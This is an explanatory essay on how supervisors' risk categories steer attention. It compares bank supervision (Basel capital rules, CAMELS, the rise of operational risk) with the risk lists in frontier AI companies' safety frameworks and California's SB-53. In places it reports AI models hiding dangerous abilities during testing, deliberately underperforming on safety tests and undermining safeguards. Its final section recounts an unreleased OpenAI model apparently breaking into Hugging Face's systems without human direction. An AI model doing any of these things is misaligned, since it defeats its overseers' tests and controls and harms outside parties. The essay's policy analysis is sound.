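# How Supervisors' Risk Categories Direct Attention, and How to Design Them for Frontier AI

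## Risk categories in bank supervision and in AI oversight

A risk category is a named class of risk, such as credit risk or cyberattack, that a supervisor or a company uses to assign staff, data, tests and rules. A risk taxonomy is a set of these categories with rules for sorting risks into them. Bank supervisors have worked from such lists for decades. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems have begun to publish their own, and laws in the European Union and California now refer to them.

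A list of risk categories determines which dangers someone has to examine, and it can unintentionally cause others to be ignored. A blind spot is a serious risk that goes unexamined because no category covers it or because its category gets little attention. Banking is the obvious place to study how blind spots arise, since its lists are old and its failures are well documented. But banks' losses are mostly financial, which limits how much of their experience applies to AI.

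### What a bank supervisor does

A supervisor is a public body that examines firms continuously rather than only writing rules for them. Bank supervision starts before a bank opens. Under the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision*, the licensing authority reviews the new bank's proposed owners and managers, business plan, controls and projected finances, and it can refuse the licence. The supervisor then maintains a forward-looking assessment of the bank's risks and intervenes early if the bank weakens. It spends more time on larger, riskier and more complex banks. The Committee states explicitly that these measures cannot guarantee that banks will not fail.

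Central bankers formed the Basel Committee in 1974. Its standards take effect through the national authorities that adopt them, and it supervises no banks itself (Power, 2003, *The Invention of Operational Risk*). In the United States, several agencies supervise banks, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OCC examiners must reach a minimum set of conclusions about each bank in every supervisory cycle. They present these conclusions to the bank's managers and directors and obtain commitments to fix any problems.

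### The capital requirement and what it leaves out

A bank lends mostly other people's money. When borrowers default, the shareholders' funds absorb the loss first, and depositors are safe as long as those funds last. A capital requirement is the minimum amount of these funds that a bank must hold against its measured risks.

Take a bank that has lent 100 million to a top-rated government, 100 million to a top-rated company and 100 million to a large company with no credit rating. In the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* these loans carry risk weights of 0%, 20% and 100%. Suppose that the formulas for market risk (losses on what the bank trades) and operational risk (losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events) add another 30 million. Then:

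Risk-weighted assets = (0% × 100) + (20% × 100) + (100% × 100) + 30 = 150 million

Minimum total capital = 8% × 150 = 12 million

The 8% comes from the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*. At least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, here 6.75 million, must be common equity, which is roughly the shareholders' own money. The rest of the 8% may be other instruments that absorb losses. The example omits the buffers that come on top.

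If the bank calls in the loan to the unrated company and lends the money to the government instead, its minimum drops from 12 million to 4 million. So the formula rewards some choices and penalises others. But the minimum stays at 4 million even if the government debt runs for thirty years at a fixed rate, and so will lose value if interest rates rise, as long as the bank means to hold the debt rather than trade it. It also stays the same if the directors plan to double the bank's size in a market where none of them has worked.

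Those two dangers belong to what the Basel rules call Pillar 2. Pillar 1 holds the risks with a formula for capital: credit, market and operational risk. Pillar 2 holds what the supervisor has to judge. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* names business and strategic risk, and interest-rate risk on assets outside the trading book, as factors that Pillar 1 does not take into account. It concedes that strategic and reputational risk are "not easily measurable". (A third pillar, on public disclosure, matters little here.)

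On paper, Pillar 2 lets a supervisor demand capital above the minimum and press for tighter limits or better controls. The Committee warns against treating capital as a substitute for fixing bad controls. A formula sets the Pillar 1 charge, but under Pillar 2 the supervisor has to notice the problem, argue the case against a bank that may disagree, and decide. Power remarks that this side of supervision has seemed "more humble and less glamorous" because it is harder to quantify.

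### The two American lists

American supervisors rate banks under CAMELS, named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank a composite score on the same scale. The system dates from 1979, and sensitivity to market risk was added in 1996. On 4 December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, or FFIEC (2026), which coordinates the agencies, finished the first comprehensive revision in thirty years. The revision keeps the basic structure, and the agencies still have to adopt it. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) will keep using the old version until the new one is adopted.

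CAMELS describes a bank's condition. The OCC keeps a separate list of risks, which its central handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), sets out in seven categories.

| OCC category | Where the loss comes from | In the Pillar 1 formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | A borrower or other counterparty fails to pay | Yes |
| Interest rate | Rates move against assets that the bank holds rather than trades | No, Pillar 2 |
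| Liquidity | The bank cannot meet its obligations when they fall due | No, separate liquidity rules |
| Price | Traded portfolios change in value | Yes, as market risk |
| Operational | Processes, people or systems fail, or outside events strike | Yes |
| Compliance | The bank breaks laws, rules or its own policies | Partly, through operational risk |
| Strategic | Bad business decisions, poor execution, failure to respond to change | No, Pillar 2 |

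For every category, examiners record how much risk there is, how well the bank manages it, how much concern the two together warrant, and which way the risk will probably move over the next twelve months. The categories overlap on purpose, since one product can expose a bank to several risks. The handbook calls the categories "the foundation for supervisory activities".

The list has changed. The OCC's *Categories of Risk* (1996) had nine entries, including foreign exchange risk and transaction risk. The OCC removed reputation risk from the handbook in March 2025, and its June bulletin *Bank Supervision* (2026) announced that the federal agencies had reissued 15 guidance documents with reputation risk removed. Model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused, is on neither American list.

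### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The closest equivalent in AI to bank supervisors' list of risk categories is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Their names vary ("preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy"), but they usually list a few dangers, describe how the company tests for them and what safeguards it uses, and give some account of who decides.

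The operative part is the capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. Suppose a company worries that its models might help people make biological weapons. It describes what level of help would be dangerous, such as enough to get a person with ordinary laboratory training past the hard steps. It picks tests that stand in for that level, since nobody can run the real experiment. It also decides in advance what protection such a model would need, perhaps stronger security against theft and filters on what users can ask. Then it tests each new model. If the results reach the threshold, the safeguards have to be in place, and the company should stop developing or releasing the model until they are. Stelling and colleagues also want a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may turn up unexpectedly.

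This resembles Pillar 1, in that a measurement carries a consequence agreed beforehand. But the company writes the threshold itself, and the consequence is often soft. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as a pause. (They graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document.)

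California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whereas in banking it means a threat to the financial system as a whole, such as one bank's failure bringing down others.

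### How a category can direct attention

Suppose a clerk in a bank's payments department sends 400,000 to the wrong account and the bank recovers half of it. The bank has no category for such errors, so it records the loss under the department's running costs. The branch network had a similar loss last spring, but nobody connects the two.

When a supervisor names operational risk as a category, the bank appoints a head of operational risk, because somebody has to answer for it. That person can justify asking for staff and software by pointing out that the supervisor expects it. The staff design a form for reporting losses, which records the date, amount and cause of a clerk's mistake. Once there are enough entries, the bank can total them, compare departments and send the board a figure, which may also be used in setting the capital requirement. The examiner must reach a conclusion on every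 category and therefore asks about operational risk at each examination. When another payment is misdirected, the directors know whom to blame, which gives the head of operational risk a reason to look for problems early or to argue that a problem belongs to someone else's category.

A risk category can bring six things: an owner, a budget, a data field, a number, a question from the examiner and someone to blame. The order can vary, and quite possibly the examiner's question comes first and the bank builds the rest to answer it. A category may also bring only some of the six. Strategic risk at an American bank, for example, comes with an examiner's question but no Pillar 1 number. AI has a different gap. A listed danger usually comes with tests, but when Stelling and colleagues checked the twelve frameworks for a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was 0%.

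Staff who spend time on the listed categories have less time to look for anything unusual, so a list can lead them to miss some risks even as it helps them catch others.

Supervisors may name a risk because people already worry about it, so that the list records attention rather than directing it. Power gives this view some support. The 8% ratio in the first Basel accord, in 1988, had no rationale except that it roughly matched what most banks already did. The Basel Committee was also already reviewing its rules before the rogue trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings bank in 1995, the case that later became the standard illustration of operational risk. To show that a category steers attention, we need cases where the category changed and behaviour followed, while the danger itself stayed much the same.

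### Three ways a list can fail

A blind spot can mean that no category exists for a risk. Individual employees may know about the danger, but nobody has to report on it. Operational risk was in roughly this position in the early 1990s, when it was a leftover category for whatever the credit and market specialists did not handle. Closing a list of risks or factors makes this failure more likely. Under the CAMELS text still in use, examiners assess each component on its listed factors "but not limited to" them. The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would delete those words. Examiners could add a factor only for exceptional circumstances or evolving business practices, and would have to document why. This would make assessments more predictable for banks but leave examiners with somewhat less freedom to pursue a hunch. The gap is wider at AI companies, most of which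 Stelling and colleagues scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

In other cases the category exists but is too coarse, or out of date. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as acting Comptroller until February 2025, gave an example of each in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Before 2008, investors and regulators grouped ordinary company debt and complex repackaged mortgage debt under the same top rating, AAA, and treated both as low-risk. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors and banks sorted deposits in several ways, such as retail versus wholesale. When depositors lost confidence, what mattered was whether their deposits were insured, and the uninsured depositors ran. This kind of failure is hard to catch because the risk already has a category, so nobody looks for a gap. Hsu adds that people respond to the label in the meantime, so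 dealers will make more of a product if a AAA rating makes it easy to sell.

A category can also exist and fit well but carry no weight. Strategic risk, for example, is on the OCC's list but adds nothing to the Pillar 1 minimum. Agencies can also reduce the weight of an existing category. Under the existing CAMELS text, examiners give management "special consideration" in the composite score, and when the agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025, they found management the most influential of the six components. The May proposal would drop the special consideration. It would also generally reserve a poor management score for weaknesses that create material financial risk, with exceptions for problems such as unreliable reporting and serious lawbreaking. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objects that less scrutiny of management would cause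 supervisors to miss clear signs of future problems. The FFIEC argues that ratings should track a bank's financial condition and that faults in policies and paperwork had been counting for too much. The disagreement is about timing, because if bad management usually shows before losses do, supervisors who wait for material financial risk lose the early warning. Management would remain a CAMELS component under the proposal, so the list of components would not show the change.

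A rough way to tell how a list of risk categories needs to change is to ask staff where a specific danger belongs. If they can't say, the list needs a new category. If they put it among risks that would behave quite differently under stress, the category is too coarse and needs to be split or updated. If the danger fits a category but nobody can name a decision that the category changed last year, the category has no practical effect and needs to be tied to consequences.

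### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks have loss data because borrowers default every week, and they can check their market-risk models against later price movements. No such record exists for the AI harms that worry people most, and a company that waited for one would act too late. Measurements of AI risk are also less reliable. Borrowers can conceal information from a bank, but in AI testing the system itself might conceal a dangerous ability, as Stelling and colleagues note.

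The United States alone has thousands of banks, so an examiner can see when one is out of line with its peers. An AI overseer with only twelve companies' frameworks to compare hardly has a peer group. Several of the twelve companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry at once.

Risk categories for AI may also go out of date faster than those for banks. American supervisors went thirty years between comprehensive revisions of CAMELS, and the old categories remained at least usable for most of that time. AI abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist. Hsu, writing about banks' own use of AI, urges supervisors to revisit their frameworks frequently and not to force AI into categories that look "close enough".

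Harm from AI may also be harder to undo than harm from a bank failure. Banking crises do lasting damage, but governments can recapitalise a bank and compensate its depositors, and supervisors have generally learned from one failure in time for the next. Stelling and colleagues point out that an AI-enabled biological weapon, or a loss of control over an autonomous system, might leave little chance to learn anything.

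The analogy between bank supervision and AI oversight is weakest for capital. Capital works as a buffer in banking because the losses are financial and fall on the firm that holds it. If an AI developer's model helped somebody start an epidemic, the developer's capital could pay some of the claims, but no amount of it would cure the people who fell ill. AI has no counterpart to the 8% minimum capital ratio, and a company that reaches a capability threshold has to respond with safeguards. AI oversight is therefore closer to Pillar 2, which depends heavily on controls and judgement, than to the formulas of Pillar 1.

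## Evidence that supervisors' categories changed what banks measured

Operational risk is the best case for testing whether a supervisor's category changes what banks do. Within about ten years, it went from a label for risks that fit no other category to a risk with its own capital requirement, and banks left written records of what they did during that time.

### From leftover to capital requirement

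Banks have always lost money to fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and clerks' mistakes. Power dates the phrase "operations risk" to 1991 and its wide use to the second half of the 1990s. The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998) summarizes interviews with about thirty large banks. Many still treated operational risk as a category for whatever risks were left over. Few measured it regularly, many had no historical data on their own losses, and only a handful acknowledged any large ones. About half had a manager formally responsible for measuring and monitoring operational risk. Most thought it was too early for supervisors to prescribe how to measure it.

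In June 1999 the Committee still proposed a capital requirement for operational risk, as part of the new rules that became Basel II. By 2001 it had moved the risk into Pillar 1. It first set the benchmark at 20% of banks' existing minimum capital, a ratio taken from observed practice. Bankers protested, including Charles Scharf, then chief financial officer of Bank One, who complained that required capital would rise materially "without a commensurate increase in risk", according to American Banker's *Making Basel Better*. The Committee later cut the benchmark to 12%.

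Critics also doubted the motive for the new emphasis on operational risk. Basel II was going to measure credit risk more finely, which would lower the minimum capital requirement for many banks. The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Power quotes, thought the emphasis was partly "just a smokescreen" for an add-on that would make up the difference. In a comment letter, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago likewise suspected that worry about operational risk was only part of the reason.

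Meanwhile, the category created jobs with titles such as "operational risk manager". The Royal Bank of Scotland appointed a Head of Group Operational Risk who reported to the same director as the heads of credit and market risk. Internal auditors, until then fairly junior, were listened to in a way they had not been in the 1980s. Lawyers relabelled some of their advice as "legal risk" management. Power suggests asking who is "reinventing themselves in the name of operational risk", which is useful because some of the apparent change was old work under a new name.

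Writers also applied the term "operational risk" to earlier disasters, such as Leeson's at Barings and one at Japan's Daiwa Bank, where a bond trader in the New York office confessed in 1995 to hiding about $1.1 billion of losses. Leeson lost Barings' money on Japanese share prices, so people could have classified the case as market risk, or simply as bad management. Power argues that people could retell Barings and Daiwa as textbook failures of operational risk only after the Committee had made it a separate category. The category itself partly produced the usual story that the scandals revealed the risk and supervisors then responded.

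For evidence that banks' attention had shifted, Power looked at the annual reports of ten major banks in Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Only two had mentioned operational risk before 1998. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and, as Power says, unsystematic. *Determinants of Operational Risk Reporting in the Banking Industry* (Helbok and Wagner, 2005) found a similar result in a larger sample, using four years of reports from each of 59 large banks in North America, Europe and Asia.

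| Annual reports of 59 banks | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that mention operational risk | 41% | 92% |
| Average words on operational risk | 97 | 397 |
| Operational risk as a share of all mentions of credit, market and operational risk | 10% | 22% |

No rule required banks to report any of this at the time. Helbok and Wagner also scored what the reports covered. Coverage of how banks defined and managed operational risk roughly tripled, while coverage of the coming regulation rose almost sixfold, from 6% of the possible items to 34%. Banks with less capital or lower profits tended to write more. Helbok and Wagner think these banks had more reason to reassure investors and keep supervisors away, though their data can't show which audience mattered more. However, a bank could quadruple its word count on a risk without recording any more losses.

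### The definition and the seven event types

Measuring operational risk required a definition, and a trade-association survey in 1997 had found several. The Basel Committee adopted a version that industry groups had worked out by 1999. The current definition, in the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, covers failed processes, people and systems, external events, and legal risk. It excludes strategic and reputational risk.

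Seven types of loss event fall under the definition. The shares in the table below cover losses of $10,000 or more. They come from the Federal Reserve System's *Results of the 2004 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2005), a later American exercise in which 23 institutions submitted their loss records.

| Event type | Example | Share of losses by number | Share by value |
|---|---|---|---|
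| Internal fraud | A trader conceals unauthorised positions | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| External fraud | An outsider forges a cheque or hacks a system | 39.0% | 5.1% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Staff sue for discrimination | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Clients, products and business practices | The bank sells customers an unsuitable product | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Damage to physical assets | An earthquake wrecks a branch | 0.7% | 1.4% |
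| Business disruption and system failures | The payment system goes down | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount | 35.3% | 9.6% |

(The remaining 4% of losses, with under 1% of the value, did not fit one type.)

Leeson's trades would fall under internal fraud, which accounts for less than 1% of the money lost. Rogue trading on that scale is so rare that a few years of data from 23 institutions could easily include no cases, so the low figure doesn't prove that the danger was small. But a bank working only from its own records would have had little reason to worry about rogue trading, even though it had made operational risk famous.

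### Banks collected the data they could

Power noticed this problem while the rules were still under negotiation. The category was created because of rare, enormous losses, but banks had the least data on these. They had plenty of records of card fraud, payment errors and other modest losses, because their computer systems already produced them. Modellers needed numbers, so they used those records. Power concludes that organisations tend to collect whatever data they can get rather than what they need.

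Staff also had reasons to misreport losses. If a reported loss raises the capital that head office charges to a department, the department has a motive to hide it or call it a credit loss. An in-house lawyer has no such motive, since near misses make the lawyer's role look more important. A manager who wants a larger budget may overstate the problem. Some banks tried to make up for the shortage of data on large losses by pooling their records, but a model built on other banks' losses is less specific to the bank that uses it, and internal models were supposed to be specific to each bank.

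The later loss data mostly support Power's view. In the Federal Reserve System's exercise, six institutions that recorded losses of any size for most or all of their business supplied 96.3% of the 1.5 million losses but only 21.8% of the value. Nine that reported only losses of $10,000 or more supplied 1.5% of the losses and 74% of the value. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers a larger international exercise four years later, in which 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. Losses of €20,000 or more were about 1.6% of the total number but 90% of the value. The twenty largest losses alone made up 29.5% of the value.

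Counting small losses was useful, as Power acknowledges. They add up, and a bank that sees card fraud rising month by month can act on it. The problem arises when someone treats a long list of small losses as evidence about large ones.

The Committee's scheme also fitted the largest losses badly, though it worked well for smaller ones. Besides the seven event types, the Committee had defined eight lines of business, such as retail banking and asset management. In the American data, losses outside all eight lines made up 70.8% of the total value and included the five largest losses. Most of that value came from losses that spanned several lines.

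### The internal-model approach and its withdrawal

Basel II let qualifying banks calculate their own capital requirements for operational risk under the Advanced Measurement Approach. A bank usually estimated how often each kind of loss occurs and how large those losses are, then simulated a very large number of years to find the total annual loss that only the worst year in a thousand would exceed. The bank's capital requirement was roughly equal to that total.

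A bank with five years of records was thus estimating a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. Such estimates were bound to be unstable, as the American data illustrate. The participating institutions recorded $2.0 billion of losses of $10,000 or more in 2003, and $15.0 billion in only the first half or three quarters of 2004. A model fitted at the end of 2003 would have given very little indication of that increase.

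Banks made up for missing data with other banks' losses and with scenarios, which are hypothetical disasters whose losses their experts estimated. At many banks in the 2008 exercise, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about twenty to one. Using scenarios is a reasonable response to missing data, but it makes the capital figure largely a matter of judgement, even though the figure comes from a statistical model and looks like a measurement. The Federal Reserve System had already found that banks gave the various inputs widely different weights. The banks also supplied no empirical support for their assumptions about whether different kinds of loss would occur together.

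Banks that used internal models held less capital against operational risk, typically 10.8% of gross income, compared with 12.8% at other banks and 15% under the simplest Basel formula. Yet they reported more large losses for their size. The typical internal-model bank held €16.9 million of capital for each loss of €100,000 or more in a year, compared with €28.9 million at the typical other bank. The Basel Committee cautions that internal-model banks were larger and better at recording losses, which would exaggerate this second gap. Better recording can't explain the first gap, because gross income does not depend on how carefully a bank logs its errors. Perhaps the internal-model banks were better run, but they also had an obvious reason to prefer models that produced low capital figures.

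The Committee withdrew the approach in its December 2017 standard, part of Basel III. It said that capital for operational risk had been too small to cover some banks' losses during and after the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and weak controls were hard to estimate with internal models. When it first proposed the change, it had also criticized the models for being complex and for producing results that could not be compared across banks.

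The replacement starts from a figure called the business indicator, which is built from the bank's interest, fee and trading income. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion and average operational losses of €18 million a year:

Business component = (12% × 1,000) + (15% × 1,000) = €270 million

Loss component = 15 × 18 = €270 million

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business component)^0.8) = 1

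Capital = business component × multiplier = €270 million

If the bank's average losses double, the loss component rises to €540 million, the multiplier to about 1.24 and the capital to about €335 million. Capital therefore rises much less than in proportion to losses. National supervisors may also set the multiplier at 1, in which case a bank's own losses do not affect the capital the formula requires.

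The categories are still in use, although the models have been dropped. The Basel Committee's current standard requires larger banks to have ten years of good loss data, and a supervisor can ask them to sort it into the same seven event types. Supervisors were able to name a risk and make banks keep records of it without a reliable estimate of the worst case.

### What examiners wrote about

Loss records show what banks did, and *Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca (2016), covers the supervisors' side. It draws on about 38,000 confidential findings that Federal Reserve examiners issued between 2009 and 2014. Each finding names a fault and requires the bank to fix it. The descriptions average about 150 words.

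The 38,000 findings were too many to sort by hand, so the economists used a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. It produced five groups, which they labelled compliance and regulation, internal controls, risk modelling, loan portfolio, and capital and liquidity. "Stress testing" and "model validation" were typical of the risk-modelling group. The groups only partly match the Federal Reserve's internal categories. Staff had filed nearly all the loan-portfolio findings under credit risk, while the risk-modelling findings came from several internal categories.

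*A Peek behind the Curtain of Bank Supervision* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), by the same authors, distinguishes two reasons why a bank might receive more findings: examiners may be more worried about it, or they may be examining it more closely. Worry had a modest effect, with poorly rated banks receiving 0.35 more findings a quarter than well-rated ones. The effect of closer examination was much larger. After allowing for size, the 32 bank holding companies that went through the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, received about five and a half more findings a quarter than others. Almost half of the extra findings concerned risk modelling.

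Bigger banks are more complicated, and a simple adjustment for size might miss that, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared banks on either side of $50 billion in assets, roughly the size at which the stress tests began to apply. Holding companies with $25–50 billion received about one new finding a quarter, and those with $50–75 billion received about four. Banks with $10–25 billion received about as many as those with $25–50 billion, and the very largest received about as many as those with $50–75 billion. Greater complexity presumably does not explain such a sharp jump at $50 billion.

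Poorly rated banks received more findings than better-rated banks in every category except risk modelling. Unlike an increase in capital and liquidity findings, an increase in risk-modelling findings was not associated with a later downgrade or formal legal action. The economists suggest that either banks fixed the faults promptly or supervisors thought them less urgent. The first explanation is hard to believe, because risk-modelling findings took about 500 days to close on average, compared with under 270 for compliance findings. The stress tests seem to have led examiners to find many faults that had little to do with which banks were in trouble at the time. The faults could still matter, because a bad model may do no harm until conditions change.

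The jump at $50 billion is limited evidence because few banks sit near the line, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation after the crisis, called for closer supervision of large banks generally. The stress tests also required banks to build new models, which gave examiners new models to criticise, but if anything that is an example of supervisors shaping what banks measure.

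Examiners turned to the models because of a programme of work with its own staff, deadlines and published results, rather than a formal category, since model risk is on neither of the two American lists. On banks' earnings calls, stock analysts also asked more about risk modelling where examiners had raised it more, which the economists attributed to the tests being public. Analysts' questions overlapped little with examiners' concerns about compliance or internal controls.

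### Other explanations for the same facts

Scandals at Barings and Daiwa could instead have prompted banks to measure operational risk and supervisors to name it, without either influencing the other. The Basel Committee's 1998 interviews partly support this explanation. Before the Committee proposed a capital requirement, boards were already paying more attention to operational risk, budgets for it were rising, and half the banks interviewed had someone in charge of it. Basel II therefore did not create the field from nothing.

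Scandal explains the timing less well. Three years after Barings, few banks measured operational risk regularly. Of the 23 institutions in the American exercise, 6 supplied loss data for 1999, 7 for 2000, 13 for 2001, 17 for 2002 and 22 for 2003, so most of the growth came after the Committee announced that capital requirements would depend on operational risk. However, the institutions were volunteers, some were preparing for the new rules, and some may have had older records that they didn't submit. There is also no comparison group of similar banks that never expected a capital requirement. The evidence that the category caused banks to start keeping loss records is therefore moderate.

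There is better evidence that supervisors' categories shaped the form of the records. The agencies let institutions submit losses under their own headings, and most were already using the seven Basel event types internally. A frightened board might well order a loss database, but it would not independently come up with a category called "clients, products and business practices".

Market risk fits the explanation that supervisors name risks because banks have learned to model them. The Committee let banks use their own market-risk models in 1996 because modelling was most advanced there. But it proposed a capital requirement for operational risk when few banks could measure that risk, and afterwards asked 30 banks for their losses from 1998 to 2000. American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk* describes that survey as apparently the start of an effort to answer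 the critics with data. This order of events is strong evidence that a category can come before the ability to measure it. Once the category existed, what banks could measure still determined which losses they counted.

Goodhart's complaint about a smokescreen gives a reason to doubt the scandal explanation, which assumes that the capital requirement was a response to growing alarm about operational risk. If the Committee wanted the requirement partly to replace capital that banks were about to save elsewhere, then it was introduced partly for reasons unrelated to that alarm, and the later growth in loss records is harder to attribute to the alarm. This falls some way short of an experiment, but an unrelated reason for the requirement is the kind of evidence one would look for to separate its effect from that of the alarm.

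Hindsight is harder to correct for. Power warns that people retold the collapse of Barings to fit the category of operational risk, and any tidy history of operational risk, including Power's, may have the same flaw. The interviews and annual reports reduce this problem somewhat, because they date from the time and weren't produced to prove a point about categories. But they don't correct for the choice of case, since researchers study operational risk because it caught on. Supervisors may have named other risks in the same years that banks ignored, and a fair test would include those too.

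Even the successful case doesn't isolate the effect of a name, because banks got the name together with a capital requirement, a standard form for loss data and the prospect of examiners asking about all of it. Annual-report coverage rose years before any bank had to hold the capital, so expecting a consequence was apparently enough to get banks to write about the risk. But none of this evidence shows that a label alone changes what a bank measures, and in the stress tests examiners' attention shifted substantially without a label. The evidence does support the claim that categories change measurement when supervisors attach work or money to them.

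The evidence is weakest on whether attention to one risk takes attention away from others, as the worry about blind spots assumes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues come closest to testing this. The more findings a bank already had open, the longer it took to close a new one, as one would expect if its staff were stretched. A 1% larger backlog was associated with closing times about 0.28% longer, or 0.07% longer in a stricter comparison that followed the same bank over time. The economists point out that banks with large backlogs may simply be in worse shape. The result also concerns how quickly banks fix known problems, rather than whether they miss unknown ones.

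## The risk categories AI companies and laws use now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework with three or four main risk categories. All three list biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. They disagree about cyberattacks, manipulation, nuclear weapons and models that escape human control.

OpenAI has two lists of risk categories. The first is in its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has three tracked categories that OpenAI measures at every covered release and five research categories for which it is still working out the threats and tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this policy because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI has apparently not published a replacement yet, so the April 2025 version still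 stands. The second list is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which exists to satisfy California's SB-53 and the EU's code of practice. Its four categories are those the EU code specifies: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and sets four thresholds. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and covers four risk domains.

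SB-53 defines catastrophic risk instead of listing domains. It covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

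| Danger | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI, Governance | Anthropic | Google | SB-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Yes, but no tiers of its own | No | Yes, within CBRN | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Yes | No | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Manipulation | No | Exploratory | No | Exploratory | No |
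| Loss of control | Research, in several parts | Mostly exploratory | Yes, as sabotage | Yes, at a lower level | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Within loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Least harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | No number | No number in the thresholds | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident |

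The overlap between the dangers that companies and laws list is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawmakers may have started from the companies' lists. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### What each list sorts

A list can sort dangers by what a model can do, who misuses it, how it behaves on its own, or what harm results. Current lists use all four bases, often in the same document.

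OpenAI defines its tracked categories by capability, so a cyberattack falls in the same category whether the attacker is a criminal gang or the model itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

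Sorting risks by capability is attractive because a company can test for a capability before anyone gets hurt. But the test doesn't show whether anybody will use the capability. Two of OpenAI's research categories therefore cover a model's propensity as well as its ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests ("sandbagging") and to undermine its safeguards.

Google first sorts risks by who does the harm. Misuse, where "threat actors" use the model to cause harm, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. A separate group covers machine-learning research and misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own conduct. Most thresholds in both groups are capabilities.

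The group a risk is placed in decides whether Google has to judge its safeguards good enough before high-risk internal use. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google has to make that judgment about its deployment safeguards before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally. In the misalignment group, the same duty extends to high-risk internal use. Google's reason for the difference is that ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal with misuse by its own staff, and this may well be right.

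Anthropic calls its entries capability or usage thresholds, and its two weapons thresholds are about capability. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. It crosses the second if it can substitute for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

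Anthropic's third threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, also depends on how heavily people rely on the AI systems and how much access the systems have to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, and a capability test run before release would not detect that.

### One break-in under five lists

In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It seems that no human attacker was directing the model.

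In the Preparedness Framework, the ability to break in falls under Cybersecurity, which is a tracked category. Getting past OpenAI's own restrictions falls under Undermining Safeguards, and doing all of it without direction falls under Long-range Autonomy. Both are research categories. In the Governance Framework, the incident fits best under loss of control, which includes evading the developer's controls. That framework's cyber category is about "enabling" attacks, and its first example is help for malicious actors.

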